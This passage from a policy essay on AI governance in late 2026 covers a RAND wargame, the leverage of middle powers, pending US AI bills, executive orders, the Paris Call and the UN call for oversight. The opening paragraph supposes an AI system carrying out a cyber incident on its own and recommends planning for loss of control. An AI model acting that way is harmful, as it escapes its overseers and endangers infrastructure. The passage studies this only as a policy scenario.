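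The players' response depended heavily on whom they blamed. They could consider retaliation if they suspected a foreign government. But if an AI system had acted alone, retaliation would be pointless and perhaps disastrous, and they might need that same government's help to stop the system. RAND recommended that governments prepare ways to analyze AI and cyber incidents quickly, strengthen essential infrastructure, plan for a loss of control over AI, and set up communication channels in advance.

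An exercise like this can show which tools are missing, but not how often real officials would make the same choices, because players know that nobody will die and the designers decide what evidence they see. It is still a cheap way to test an option before anyone needs it. For example, the United States and China could rehearse a false alarm over their new incident channel to find out whether anyone has decided who should answer it.

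### What different countries can change

The United States and China can change the course of advanced AI directly, because their companies build the leading systems. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have access to about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones.

Other countries can influence the United States and China only through something those two need. Using the figures from the earlier decision model, a country that could raise the chance of a US-China treaty by only 0.2 percentage points would gain 0.16 units from doing so, but it would gain 1.8 units from a hedge at home that added 2 units to the default future. Most middle-sized countries should therefore put domestic preparation first, unless they have a special source of influence.

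Britain's influence comes from expertise. Its AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of CAISI, according to Winter and Bullock, and successive governments have treated hiring researchers from leading AI companies as one of the main measures of its success. The institute tests models before their release, sometimes together with CAISI, and shares its results with CAISI. That gives British officials early knowledge of the models and gets them heard in Washington. But American companies and the US government don't have to act on the institute's findings, and its report on GPT-6 Astra came out after the model had gone on sale.

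The institute therefore both shapes and hedges. Its tests may make an American release safer, and if they don't, British hospitals and banks can still use the findings to prepare. This makes it a better investment for Britain than a diplomatic campaign that would achieve nothing if the two larger powers ignored it.

The Dutch government, unlike Britain's, can affect how many chips China makes, because the Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips. Fist and colleagues call one type, which uses deep ultraviolet light, the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips, and existing controls don't yet keep it out of all of China. The Dutch government's freedom is limited, though. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would have the United States negotiate with allies over such exports and impose its own controls if necessary.

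Even a country without a company like ASML may have some leverage if it hosts data centers. The White House says Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on American chips that it accessed through cloud services in Thailand. An agreement between the United States and China would leave a large gap if it ignored such countries. Fist and colleagues want countries with national AI institutes to develop common guidelines and verification methods, which they could offer to others.

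### Rules, options and pledges in late 2026

The table classifies the main proposals from the end of the year.

| Proposal | What it would do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Create a regulator that can block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards | Mostly an option |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Mostly a rule |
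| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Set safety standards, place government testers inside companies, and let officials limit the growth of AI capabilities | Both |
| Paris Call | Commit signers to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents | A pledge that could become an option |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Ask countries to develop a global framework within a year | A request for rules |

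The three American proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, so each would build capacity as well as set rules. They differ in how soon the government would have to use that capacity. Under the MONITOR Act, officials would decide on every release. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require a company to limit how quickly its models' abilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. That power is an option CAISI could leave unused, whereas the bill's safety standards and its liability for harm that models do to third parties are rules.

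A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is almost entirely a way to keep options open. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a response to the employees' petition in July. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors, which would help officials see a danger coming but wouldn't give them the power to stop it.

The White House has moved faster than Congress. A June order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before releasing them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In September the administration issued another order and reached an agreement with the industry, and the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).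 The administration's Super Intelligence Force then gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Executive action can reach companies within weeks, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months. But executive action is also easy to undo. The Biden administration's reporting rule never took effect because President Trump revoked the order behind it. An option that depends on one president's orders may therefore be gone when the next president needs it.

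The Paris Call has even less legal force. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, a November 2026 article in The Next Web, reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. It could still be useful if the signers build a working system for sharing alerts that other countries later join.

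On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can put the subject on governments' agendas, but he can't make the United States or China sign anything. A year is a very short time to negotiate a treaty among nearly 200 countries. Governments that want to meet the deadline may have to choose between a vague text that everyone accepts and a serious one that only a few countries accept.

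### Was the April essay realistic?

Winter and Bullock also defended their approach as politically realistic. In April they wrote that much more sweeping measures, such as a treaty banning advanced AI development or a moratorium on data centers, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe.

They have been right about the treaty so far, and Congress had passed none of the major AI bills by early December. In September, senators did not expect a ban on superintelligence or an AI "kill switch" bill to advance, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

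Other parts of their judgment were soon out of date. They thought the Trump administration was unlikely to create new ways of gathering information about advanced models, but the June order came about six weeks later. By August, Fist and colleagues had reported that New York had paused permits for the largest new data centers and that 14 states were considering moratoriums. These measures are much weaker than a national ban, but they show that the idea had more political support than the essay suggested.

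*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described a "remarkable shift" in the debate since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That draft would also have overridden state laws, which none of December's three main proposals would do.

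The essay was therefore a fair guide to what Congress would pass in 2026, but a poor one to what politicians would soon propose. Winter and Bullock stressed how hard technology is to predict, and politics proved hard to predict too. A group that had dropped its licensing plans in April as unrealistic would have had little to offer the senators who wanted to block unsafe models five months later. Winter and Bullock's advice was better than their forecast. They urged people who want stricter rules to support modest preparation while continuing to argue for more ambitious measures. A small organization may not have the staff for both, but drafting a bill and keeping it up to date takes far less work than campaigning for it.
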